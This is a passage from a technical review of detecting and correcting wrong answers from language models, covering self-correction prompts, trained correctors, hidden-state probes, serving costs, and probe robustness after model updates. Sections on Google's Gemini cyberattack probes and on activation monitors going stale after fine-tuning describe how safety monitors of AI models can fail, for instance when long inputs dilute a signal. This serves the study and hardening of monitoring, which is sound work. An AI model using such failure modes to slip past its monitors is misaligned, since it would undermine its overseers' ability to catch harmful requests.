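The prompt's wording also matters. Zhang tried five instructions on BoolQ with 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy, and the neutral one lowered it least. Instructions that pushed harder for a change turned more additional answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that some methods that correct themselves often still end up with lower accuracy.

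Zhang also trained a gate, a classifier that reads signals from the first answer, such as confidence and format, and decides whether to ask for a revision. These were three of the results:

| Model and task | Keep every answer | Revise every answer | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

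The gate turned a loss into a gain for Qwen2.5-7B, added almost nothing for Llama, and eliminated a gain of nearly 28 points for Qwen3-Coder. A firm should therefore compare a gated corrector with both simple policies. Zhang calls the gate results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm for every run that the gate's settings were chosen without using the test data.

### Withholding, replacing and choosing

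Withholding a flagged answer avoids the harm of a wrong answer, though it doesn't supply a right one. As before, let the harm of a wrong answer be 1 and the harm of withholding any answer be μ. Withholding every flagged answer reduces total harm if μ is smaller than the share of flagged answers that are wrong. That share is 800 of 1,700, or 47%, in the first example, and 160 of 1,140, or 14%, for the model with a 2% error rate. If μ is 0.2, or 20%, withholding reduces total harm only in the first example. The reduction there is equivalent to removing 460 wrong answers, slightly more than the 435 that the imperfect corrector achieves.

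The firm can also replace the flagged answer with a new one, generated without using the first. This helps if the new answers are right more often than the flagged ones. In the two examples, 53% and 86% of the flagged answers were right, so the new answers to the same, mostly difficult questions have to exceed those rates.

That test is hard for a plain retry to pass. If the detector responds only to the question, a fresh sample from the same model is as likely to be right as the flagged answer, so retrying doesn't raise accuracy on average. Retrying helps only if the detector can distinguish right from wrong answers to the same question, which most of the detectors tested earlier did poorly. Sending flagged questions to a stronger model avoids this problem, which is why Yang and colleagues could raise accuracy by using their error rules to pass flagged maths problems to GPT-4o.

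Choosing among several samples also needs a majority vote or a detector that can tell right from wrong answers to the same question. Neither can help if no sample is right. In *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-Based Planners* (Kumar and Cohen, 2026), a vote among five routes planned by a language model raised the share that reached the goal from 0% to 45% on a simple grid, but only from 0% to 3% in a harder maze.

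*Deep Hidden Cognition Facilitates Reliable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that selects reasoning steps before the answer is finished. It scores several candidates for the next step and keeps the one with the highest confidence. If that confidence is below 0.5, the model tries to correct the step. The extra correction helped overall, though not equally in every setting.

### Trained correctors

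A trained corrector reads the base model's output and writes a better one. A detector can learn from outputs labeled right or wrong, but each training example for a corrector must include the output it should have produced.

An early example is LMCor, which Vernikos, Bražinskas and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Small Language Models Improve Giants by Rewriting Their Outputs*. This 250-million-parameter model reads the input and five candidate outputs from a much larger base model. It can pick one, combine parts of several or make its own edits, so its output can be better than the best candidate. On a task of describing restaurants from structured data, LMCor scored 45.6 on a measure of word overlap with the reference text, while an ideal selector that always picked the closest candidate scored 37.1.

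The researchers trained one LMCor on the outputs of Google's PaLM-62B for correcting grammar, then used it with two other sizes of PaLM without retraining. These are the F0.5 scores, out of 100, which reward precise edits more than complete ones:

| Base model | Alone | With the corrector |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM-8B | 48.6 | 61.9 |
| PaLM-62B | 59.9 | 62.5 |
| PaLM-540B | 65.4 | 65.2 |

LMCor worked with all three models, but it brought them to roughly the same level. The weakest gained 13 points and the strongest lost a little. LMCor also needed a lot of training data. It did worse than PaLM-62B alone when trained on 1,000 examples, and only matched it with 10,000.

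*A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026) describes a similar finding by Welleck and colleagues, whose corrector worked about as well on a larger base model as a newly trained corrector did. No work from 2025 or 2026 seems to repeat this test with current models.

*Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) trains small models on corrections they generated themselves, which removes the need for an outside model. In one variant, the generator stays frozen and only the corrector learns. *Semantic Reasoning Denoising* (2026) tests a learned corrector on seven datasets after training it on other question sets. The corrector raised average accuracy from 67.7% to 76.4% for Llama-3-8B and from 72.9% to 80.2% for Qwen3-8B. This is good evidence that correction skills can transfer to new data, but both results are for models the corrector was built on.

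### Checks by tools

A tool can give the model information it doesn't have. A search engine can return a page with the museum's opening date, and a failed test can show which input breaks a program.

Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, check a model's mathematics while the model is still reasoning. As the model writes, a program picks out completed equations and passes them to SymPy, a computer algebra system, which compares the two sides numerically. Suppose the model writes (x + 1)² = x² + 1. At x = 2 the left side is 9 and the right side is 5, so the check fails. The system stops the model, deletes whatever it wrote after the faulty line, and adds a short note with the two values and an instruction to redo the step, from which the model continues. The system interrupts at most three times per question.

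The researchers tested three open-weight models on 2,700 symbolic maths problems, five times each:

| Base model | Accuracy alone | With checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 42% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 22% |

The models wrote 6–7% more tokens. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points among answers with a failed check and stayed about the same among the rest, as expected if the checks caused the gain. For Qwen3-30B, most of the gain came from problems that it solved on some attempts but not others.

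The note locates the error and shows the mismatch, which gives the model much more information than a flag on the final answer. But the checker tests each equation separately, so it can't detect that the model has misread the problem or chosen a method that won't work. It also doesn't check prose. The method doesn't need hidden states, but the firm must be able to interrupt the model and restart it from edited text.

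### Correction prompts that move between models

Kumar and Cohen use a simulator only while preparing the prompt. Their models plan routes through grids and mazes, and the routes often pass through walls. For each training problem, the simulator finds the first illegal move, and the system adds an example to the prompt showing which moves were allowed at that point. After 60 training problems, the prompt is fixed and the simulator is no longer needed. On the simple grid, the share of DeepSeek V3's routes that were legal rose from 40% to 89%.

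This prevents errors instead of repairing flagged ones, and it produces ordinary text that can be given to any model. The researchers gave two Claude models the same prompt that had been built from DeepSeek V3's mistakes in the harder maze. With a map of the maze in the prompt, 90% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's routes and 68% of Claude Haiku 4.5's were legal, compared with 40% of DeepSeek V3's.

The Claude models weren't run with the same prompt minus the corrections, so the test can't show how much the corrections helped. In a separate experiment, Haiku got corrections collected from its own mistakes, and 59% of its routes were legal with the map and 32% without it. With DeepSeek's corrections, 68% were legal with the map and 29% without it. The differences between the two sets of corrections are small for tests of 100 problems, so DeepSeek's corrections seem to have worked about as well as Haiku's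 own.

### Internal confidence and fixable errors

If the firm can read the base model's hidden states, it might predict which flagged errors the model can fix by itself and send only the others to a tool or a stronger model. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for a signal in the hidden states that predicts this. They gave 7,227 TriviaQA questions to Gemma 3 27B, showed it its own answers, asked whether each was correct and then asked for a second answer.

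Accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. The model approved 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones, so as a detector it had a TPR of 32% and an FPR of 2%. After rejecting a wrong answer, it nearly always gave a different one, but only about a third of the changed answers were right. By the net-gain formula, changes made after a rejection account for roughly 2.4 points of the improvement. The rest came from wrong answers that the model approved and then changed anyway.

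The researchers trained probes on the hidden state at the line break just after the answer. They compared them with signals in the model's output, such as its stated confidence and token probabilities. These are the AUROCs on wrong first answers:

| What to predict | Output signals combined | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the model rejects its answer | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether it changes its answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
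| Whether the changed answer is right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The model's stated confidence helped predict which errors it would detect, but it barely predicted which of its attempted corrections would succeed (AUROC 0.524). The probe did better, and on Qwen 2.5 7B it reached 0.774, compared with 0.568 for the output signals. An AUROC of 0.614 is still too weak to route answers reliably. The researchers didn't try an external probe, so another model's hidden states might predict fixable errors just as well.

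The signal seems to play a part in detection. When the researchers blanked out the answer inside the model, Gemma could no longer tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Restoring the hidden state at the line break in one middle layer brought back about 74% of that ability. Removing only that hidden state from a normal run made no difference, apparently because the last token of the answer carries the same information.

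### Changing the hidden states

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though its hidden states contain the right one. *Legible Failures* (Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari, 2026) studies this with a memory task. The prompt assigns an action word to each of six nouns, continues with 256 tokens of distracting text, and ends with a question about which action belongs to one of the nouns. The model often answers with the wrong action.

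The repair has four steps:

1. Train a probe on the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict the right action word, and choose the layer on validation examples.
2. For each action word c, average the hidden states of the training examples where c is the right answer. Call this average μ_c.
3. On a new question, compare the probe's answer, ĉ, with the model's answer, a. If they agree, change nothing.
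4. If they disagree, push the hidden state away from a and towards ĉ, then run the remaining layers.

The push is

h_new = h + α × ‖h‖ × (μ_ĉ − μ_a) / ‖μ_ĉ − μ_a‖

where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state and α, the strength, is 0.5. In two dimensions, if h is (3, 4), its length is 5. If the direction from μ_a to μ_ĉ is (0, 1), the new hidden state is (3, 6.5). The disagreement acts as the detector and the probe's answer as the target, so the repair doesn't need to know the right answer.

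Accuracy rose for all eight models, by 16.8 points on average, with a 95% interval of 6.6 to 28.0:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers kept | Repaired with the true target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.323 | 0.752 | 67% | 93% | 94% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.323 | 0.693 | 65% | 79% | 88% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.487 | 0.760 | 63% | 89% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.472 | 29% | 79% | 54% |
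| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.320 | 0.415 | 31% | 64% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 0.247 | 0.287 | 10% | 86% | 18% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 0.887 | 0.907 | 38% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.890 | 0.897 | 52% | 94% | 100% |

The net-gain formula explains the last row. The repair fixed about half of Qwen2.5-14B's errors, but the model was wrong only 11% of the time, so this added 5.7 points. The repair also broke 6% of the model's many right answers, which took away 5.3 points.

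In one control, pushes of the same size in random directions repaired only 2–18% of errors, so the direction matters. In another, pushes towards the true answer showed the largest share of errors that a perfect probe could repair at that layer. This was 94% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the probe limited the repair rate, but only 18% for DeepSeek-Coder, where even a perfect probe could not have helped much.

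The comparison leaves out the obvious alternative of printing the probe's answer whenever it disagrees with the model's. The researchers did try adding the probe's answer to the prompt and asking the model again. In a separate test on six models, this raised accuracy by an average of 20.5 points, but lowered it by 5.3 points for the model that was already 94% accurate. This method requires access to read hidden states but not to change them.

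The method would be hard to apply to the museum question. The memory task has 25 possible answers, all single words, and the right one is always in the prompt, so the probe can learn to predict the answer itself. An ordinary correctness probe predicts only whether an answer is right or wrong, so it gives the repair no target. Ravulapalli and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies (Roy et al. and Basu et al.) in which changing hidden states failed to correct hallucinations and errors in a clinical task. Their own method also worked less well when they didn't tune the layer and strength for each model. It then repaired at most 19% of errors on four small models outside the Pythia family.

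### Adding a term to the logits

A corrector can also leave the hidden states alone and adjust the scores that the model computes from them. Kishore (2026), in *Safe Error Correction for Language Models*, freezes Gemma 4 E2B, a small open-weight model, and adds a learned term to its logits:

u_new = u + g × W_up × GELU(W_down × h)

Here u is the list of the model's logits and h is the hidden state from its last layer. W_down compresses the 1,536 numbers in h to 128, GELU is a standard nonlinear function, and W_up expands the result to one adjustment for each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. The number g sets the overall strength of the adjustments. Together, W_down, W_up and g have about 34 million trainable values.

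In the museum example, the logits of "7" and "6" differ by log(0.55 / 0.40), or 0.32. An adjustment that raises "6" by more than that relative to "7" changes the answer to 1986. If the probabilities had been 0.99 for "7" and 0.005 for "6", the adjustment would have to exceed 5.3.

Kishore trained the term on 83,400 pairs of right and wrong answers, with a penalty for moving the token probabilities far from the base model's. This design has no detector. The strength g is the same for every input, so the adjustment applies to every token, though a firm could switch it on only for flagged answers.

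*BackPlay* (2026) trains a small correction component for a diffusion language model, a type that can fill in many tokens at once. According to the paper, another advantage of freezing the base model is that the corrector trains on the same kinds of errors it will handle in use. If the base model also changed during training, its errors would keep changing too.

Kishore's scores should be read with caution. On a 60-question exam, the base model got 7 answers right and the corrected model got 32. The paper describes this as correcting 53.3% of errors, but 53.3% is the corrected model's accuracy. It got 25 more answers right than the base model, which had made 53 errors. All 60 questions were also in the training data, word for word. On lightly reworded versions, the corrected model scored 43.3%, but there is no base model score to compare it with.

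There is also little evidence that the corrector does no harm. The corrected model scored the same as the base model on 200 MMLU questions (62.5%) and 200 BoolQ questions (72.0%), but the corrector could have fixed some answers and broken an equal number of others.

For comparison, Kishore fine-tuned the same model with LoRA. The fine-tuned model got 50 of the 60 exam questions right, but its MMLU score fell to 32.0%. The contrast suggests that a penalised adjustment to the logits can harm general performance less than fine-tuning does. The adjustment's ability to correct errors on unseen questions is still untested.

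## Serving the detector: cost, speed and engineering

A detector has to score every answer before the user sees it, while a corrector runs only on flagged answers. The detector's running cost therefore grows with traffic, and any delay it adds affects every user.

| Detector | What runs for each answer | What the firm has to build or host |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness model | one pass of a second model over the question and answer | a server for the second model |
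| Follow-up questions | about 50 short extra calls to the base model | code that sends the calls and combines the replies |
| Agreement among samples | several more full answers from the base model | code that groups the answers by meaning |
| Linear probe | one weighted sum of numbers the base model has already computed | code inside the serving software that reads hidden states |

The first three methods can work with a rented base model, but a probe requires a copy of the weights and a licence to run them.

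### Computation and waiting time

A linear probe on a hidden state of 4,096 numbers does 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions, or roughly 8,000 operations. A transformer needs about two operations per parameter for every token, so a correctness model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion per token, two million times as many as the probe. The correctness model also has to process the whole question and answer, which takes about 4.8 trillion operations for 300 tokens, while a probe that uses only the last token's hidden state still needs roughly 8,000.

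The gap in waiting time is much smaller, because a model writes one token at a time but can read all the tokens of a finished text at once. On an Nvidia A40 graphics processor (GPU), Alkiek and colleagues found that Qwen 3.5 9B took about 0.10 seconds to read a medical exam question and 0.03 seconds to write each token. An average answer of 670 tokens took 20.5 seconds. A correctness model only reads, so it adds little to that wait. In Xiao and colleagues' set-up, it added about 0.125 seconds per answer.

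Simple probes are faster still. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses a linear probe to predict whether a model needs a tool. The task is different from error detection, but the computation is the same. Reading the hidden states and running the probe took less than 0.7 milliseconds on each of six models, the largest with 70 billion parameters. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* timed four probes that were more elaborate, and the slowest took 6.7 milliseconds on a single answer that had taken 4.3 seconds to generate.

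| Method | Added time per answer | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.35–0.69 milliseconds | *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* |
| Four neural-network probes | 1.6–6.7 milliseconds | *Weakly Supervised Distillation* |
| Correctness model, 8 billion parameters | 125 milliseconds | Xiao and colleagues |
| 32-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning | 2.6 seconds | Xiao and colleagues |
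| Two extra sampled answers from a 4-billion-parameter model | 19.3 seconds | Alkiek and colleagues |

Hardware and answer lengths differ between rows, so only the large gaps are meaningful. The last row assumes the model writes the extra answers one after another. A server with spare capacity can write them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. Xiao's group also found that scoring 3,511 answers with the 32-billion-parameter model cost more than training a correctness model.

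A black-box detector can be faster than one that uses the base model's internals. *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs* (2026) describes a detector that scores a passage in 10.5 milliseconds on a CPU, without using hidden states. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured between 2 milliseconds and 3.4 seconds per prompt for methods that use the base model's own signals. Their DRIFT probe took 1.2 seconds. A logistic regression on its 49,164 inputs needs only about 100,000 operations, which take well under a millisecond, so nearly all of the 1.2 seconds must go to something else, probably extracting and moving the hidden states. The slowest method, at 3.4 seconds, was also one of the least useful, with an AUROC of 0.545 on TruthfulQA. SAPLMA reached 0.751 in 111 milliseconds, about as long as a correctness model takes.

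### Why engineering time can cost more than computation

Serving software is built to return text quickly, and extracting hidden states interferes with this. *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, by vLLM's developers, describes an earlier workaround that called the software's internal functions directly. Those functions changed with new versions, so the code needed constant maintenance. The workaround also required switching off features such as automatic batching, which processes several users' requests together.

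The size of the hidden states is another difficulty. For an input of 8,000 tokens, the hidden states from four layers of an 8-billion-parameter model contain about 131 million numbers, or 262 megabytes at two bytes each. A probe that reads one token at one layer needs only 8 kilobytes of this, so the firm should extract just that part.

vLLM now has a built-in way to save hidden states. Its documentation, vLLM's *extract hidden states*, presents it as a tool for training other models and for offline analysis, so a firm that wants to score live answers still has work to do. The documentation also warns that the last layer's saved states have not gone through the model's final normalisation step. A probe trained on normalised states would receive the wrong numbers and give bad scores without any error message.

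*vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that can read or change hidden states while vLLM is running, so it could serve both a probe and a corrector that edits those states. According to the plug-in's code repository, *vLLM Hook*, reading only the last token's state keeps the delay low for prompts of any length.

The firm can also leave its serving software unchanged. The thesis *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) generated answers with vLLM, then ran each question and answer through the Transformers library to get the hidden states. This is much easier to build, but it adds a full pass through the base model for every answer. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the probe then takes about as much compute to run as a correctness model of that size.

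A second model needs little custom code, but it uses extra memory. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) compared probes with separate guard models, which screen prompts for harmful content. The 3-billion-parameter base model used 6.5 to 7.0 gigabytes of GPU memory with a probe. With a guard model instead, the total ranged from 8.0 gigabytes for a 780-million-parameter guard to 22.8 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter guard.

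Whether a probe saves money depends on traffic. Suppose a GPU costs $2 an hour and an engineer $100 an hour. At 10,000 answers a day, a correctness model that takes 0.125 seconds per answer is busy for about 21 minutes a day. Keeping a GPU running for it all year would still cost only about $17,500, so a probe that takes more than about 175 extra hours of engineering a year, or just over four weeks, costs more than it saves. At 10 million answers a day, the correctness model needs about 15 GPUs and costs about $260,000 a year, so the same engineering work is easily worth it. To use a probe, a firm that rents its base model would also have to start hosting one, which could cost far more than either detector.

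### Google's probes for Gemini

The best-documented use of probes in a large commercial system is at Google DeepMind. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's hidden states as it processes a user's prompt, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They don't check whether Gemini's answer is right. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini for its users.

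The researchers trained probes on 3,175 examples and compared the probes with Gemini models prompted to classify the same requests. They combined false alarms and missed attacks into one weighted error, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack because attacks are very rare.

| Classifier | Weighted error | Attacks missed in long inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 2.04% | 6.1% |
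| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 2.21% | 13.4% |
| Attention probe, trained on short and long inputs | 2.38% | 1.3% |
| Sliding-window probe, trained on short inputs | 2.64% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe, trained on short inputs | 3.53% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 3.71% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe averaged over tokens, trained on short inputs | 6.18% | 99.1% |

The researchers selected the sliding-window probe for further tests. It cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted model, and its error was close to that of Flash and Pro. In the paper's main results, one version of this probe had an error of 2.50%, which beat only Flash Lite, although the paper says elsewhere that this version outperformed all the language models.

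#### Why long inputs broke the probes

The short attack prompts had fewer than 10,000 tokens, while the long inputs were mostly code and could approach a million. A probe that averages its score over all the tokens can miss an attack in that much text. If 200 attack tokens score +3 each and harmless tokens score −1, the average is +1.67 in a prompt with 100 harmless tokens. With 900,000 harmless tokens, it is −0.999, almost the same as the −1 for an entirely harmless prompt.

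An attention probe learns which tokens deserve more weight, but the harmless tokens can still outweigh the attack if there are enough of them. The sliding-window probe instead takes a weighted average over each run of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of (Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ), with j from t − 9 to t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its learned weight. Harmless text elsewhere in the input can no longer dilute the attack. However, a longer input has more windows, any of which could cause a false alarm. The sliding-window probe flagged only 1.2% of harmless long inputs, but one probe that kept the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82%.

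Training on long inputs also solved the problem, but it made training 22 times as expensive. The hidden states no longer fitted in the processors' memory, so the team had to write its own software to load them in parts. For probes that read a single layer, Kramár and colleagues recommend saving the hidden states to disk once, which makes it much faster to try new designs. Switching from the simple linear probe to the best design lowered the error by about 4 percentage points, while choosing the best of 100 training runs of the same design typically lowered it by 0.3 points.

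An attention probe can also run while the model is writing, without storing earlier hidden states. It keeps a running average A and the total weight so far, Z. When a new token arrives with weight a and score v, the update is

Z_new = Z + a

A_new = A + (a / Z_new) × (v − A)

If A is 0.2 and Z is 4, a token with weight 1 and score 1.2 raises Z to 5 and A to 0.4. The work per token stays the same however long the text gets.

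#### What carries over to wrong answers

The cost advantage should carry over to a probe for wrong answers, because it does the same arithmetic. The trouble with long inputs probably carries over too. One wrong step in a long chain of reasoning takes up few tokens, so a probe trained on short answers could miss it.

The accuracy figures don't carry over to detecting factual errors. A capable model can usually recognise a request for help with an attack by reading it, but nothing in the sentence "The museum opened in 1987" shows that the date is wrong. Google also had resources that few firms have. It owns the model and the serving software, and the paper's acknowledgements list 15 people who worked on adding probes to the production system.

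### Two-stage detectors

A firm can run a cheap detector on everything and an expensive one only where the cheap one is unsure. This needs two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, accept the case
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask the language model to decide
- if s ≥ τ₂, flag the case

If a share d of cases falls between the thresholds, the expected cost per case is

C = c_probe + d × c_model

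If the language model costs 1, the probe costs 0.0001 and d is 0.08, then C is 0.0801, about a twelfth of the cost of sending everything to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues found that passing about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone. The combination can beat Flash because the probe's very high and very low scores are sometimes right where Flash is wrong. The evidence for the lower error is weaker than the evidence on cost, since the error bars overlap for most of the settings they compared. An appendix to the paper gives the share of cases passed to Flash as about 3%, so the saving could be larger than the 8% figure implies.

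To choose the thresholds, the researchers first send every validation case to the language model. They then shift cases to the probe from both ends of its range, starting with those that add the fewest errors for each call saved. Each step gives a pair of thresholds with its own cost and error, and the firm can pick the pair that suits its budget.

To detect wrong answers, the second stage could be a correctness model. If the probe sent 8% of answers to it and each took 0.125 seconds to check, the average added delay would be 10 milliseconds, though each doubtful answer would still wait 0.125 seconds. The second stage has to be more accurate than the probe on the doubtful answers in particular. If neither detector can identify a wrong opening date for the museum, the second check adds delay and computation without improving accuracy.

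The detector's accuracy can affect the total cost more than its own running cost does. On MedQA, the system that Alkiek and colleagues built first answers directly, which takes 9.8 seconds, and then reasons at length for another 81.0 seconds only if a probe doubts the first answer. That happened for 28.6% of questions:

9.8 + 0.286 × 81.0 = 33.0 seconds

FrugalGPT, an earlier method that scores the answer's text with a small language model, sent 75% of questions on to long reasoning. It averaged 70.6 seconds, with almost the same accuracy (85.6% compared with 85.7%). Both scorers need almost no compute, so the difference in time comes from how often they rejected an answer that was good enough. The comparison favours the probe because it used the fine-tuned version of the base model. Without the fine-tuning, the probe system's accuracy was 83.2% at 36.5 seconds. The text scorer was also far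 smaller than an 8-billion-parameter correctness model.

### Numerical differences in serving

The same model can compute slightly different hidden states for the same text, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. On a GPU, the order of additions can depend on how many requests the server is processing together, so server load can change a user's result. Results can also differ between programs. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* found small but significant differences in token probabilities between vLLM and Transformers, the two programs it combined.

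In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) measured how often such differences change a probe's classification. The study trained 768 probes on three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, then varied the number of requests processed together and the number format. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative and text messages as spam or not.

When the probes read the end of the prompt, where the text was always identical, only 0.076% of verdicts changed. More changed once the model had started writing:

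| Token the probe reads | All verdicts changed | Text had stayed the same | Text had diverged | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% | 0.18 points |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% | 0.23 points |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% | 0.31 points |

The probes were stable, but the text they were applied to could vary. If two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a tiny rounding difference can decide which one the model writes, and everything after it may then differ. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the number of requests processed together made the output diverge by the 20th token in 25% of cases. With 32-bit numbers, the same change did not alter any tokens or verdicts.

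After a change to its servers, a firm should compare the detector's verdicts answer by answer as well as its accuracy, because accuracy alone would miss most of the changes. At the 20th token, 2.76% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because about as many verdicts switched in one direction as in the other. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 percentage points.

Testing an error detector takes an extra step because its labels describe the model's answer. Khatri's labels describe the prompt, so a review stays positive whatever the model writes next. But if an answer changes from "1987" to "1986", its correctness label changes too, and the probe should change its verdict. The firm can measure the numerical differences alone by running the same stored answers through both server set-ups and comparing the scores. It can then generate new answers, grade them and measure the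 AUROC again.

Khatri suggests two ways to reduce the problem in deployment. The firm can use software whose results don't depend on how many requests it processes together, or it can run the finished text through the model again under fixed settings before probing it. The second method requires an extra pass for every answer. The firm should also check for invalid numbers, because in float16, a different 16-bit format, Gemma-3-4B's values grew too large to represent and most of its hidden states became unusable.

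The rates for an error detector could be higher than Khatri's. The study processed at most 16 requests together, fewer than a busy server does, and its probes were up to 99% accurate on the spam task. Many error detectors separate right from wrong answers much less clearly, so more of their scores lie close to the threshold, where a small numerical difference can change the verdict.

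## When the base model is updated or replaced

A firm rarely keeps a base model unchanged for long. It may compress the model to make it cheaper to run, fine-tune it on its own documents, or switch to a different model, and each change affects a detector differently.

Compression usually means quantization, which stores each weight in fewer bits (for example, 4 instead of 16) and is meant to keep the outputs the same. Fine-tuning is meant to change the outputs, and often uses LoRA or QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model. Neither changes the number of layers or the length of the hidden states, so an old probe still runs, and no error message appears if its scores have become unreliable. A probe that has lost accuracy this way is called stale. If a replacement model has hidden states of a different length, the old probe can't run.

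### How a probe can miss a signal that is still there

The toy probe described earlier had weights of (2, −2). It gave every correct answer a score of 2 and every wrong one −2, for an AUROC of 1. Suppose that an update rotates all the hidden states by a quarter turn, so that (h₁, h₂) becomes (−h₂, h₁):

| Answer | Label | Old hidden state | New hidden state | Score with old weights | Score with weights (2, 2) |
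|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | (4, 3) | (−3, 4) | −14 | 2 |
| B | correct | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | −6 | 2 |
| C | correct | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| D | wrong | (2, 3) | (−3, 2) | −10 | −2 |
| E | wrong | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | −2 | −2 |
| F | wrong | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | 6 | −2 |

The old probe now orders only three of the nine pairs correctly, an AUROC of 0.33. The right and wrong answers are as far apart as before, but now in a direction that the old probe doesn't measure. A probe with weights of (2, 2) separates them perfectly.

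If the update instead shifts every h₁ down by 2, all the old probe's scores fall by 4. The ranking stays perfect, but the estimated probability that each of A, B and C is correct drops from 0.88 to 0.12, so a threshold of 0.5 flags every answer.

### Testing probes after an update

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of the same models. The four safety tasks were recognising harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and unsafe prompts among harmless ones that look similar. Duan tested twelve kinds of update at six layers, with five probes per setting, each trained on a different subset of the data. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, so there were 2,520 tests in total.

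| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
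| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Quantization did little harm to the probes, while fine-tuning made many of them stale. Merging the LoRA matrices into the model's weights made no difference, so the damage comes from the fine-tuning and not from how the server applies it. The exact percentages are less certain than they would be with 2,520 independent cells, because the cells cover only two models and many differ only in which examples the probe trained on.

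The damage also varied by task, and was more common where probes had been weaker before the update. The share of probes that lost at least 0.05 was 57% for personal information (median AUROC before the update 0.848), 36% for harmful requests (0.946), 21% for high-stakes situations (0.983) and 8% for unsafe prompts (0.993). Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, and some of the fine-tuning specifically changed how the models handled personal information. But correctness probes often score closer to 0.85 than to 0.99, so they could be fragile too.

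Two other results are worrying for error detectors. In a small check of 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues found the best correctness probes.

Duan tested only safety classification tasks, so answer correctness still has to be tested. Correctness may be harder because an update can change the base model's answer, and therefore whether that answer is labeled correct.

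There is some evidence that the signal for correctness survives quantization. *DECK* (2026) ran the same questions and answers through 4-bit and 16-bit versions of Llama-3-8B. The last layer's hidden states had an average cosine similarity of 0.98, where 1 means the same direction, and a probe trained on the 16-bit version reproduced the 4-bit result. This doesn't show that one probe works on both versions.

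### Realigning a probe without labels

In 42 cells, Duan trained new probes on the updated models, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. The information was therefore still in the hidden states, as in the toy example. A cheaper repair keeps the old probe and maps the new hidden states back to where the old ones were:

1. Collect a set of prompts, which need no labels.
2. Run each prompt through both versions of the model and save the hidden states at the layer and token the probe reads.
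3. Fit a linear map, A, that brings A·h_new as close as possible to h_old, by minimising Σ‖A·h_new − h_old‖².
4. Score new inputs with the old probe: s = σ(w·(A·h_new) + b).

In the toy example, A would be a quarter turn in the opposite direction.

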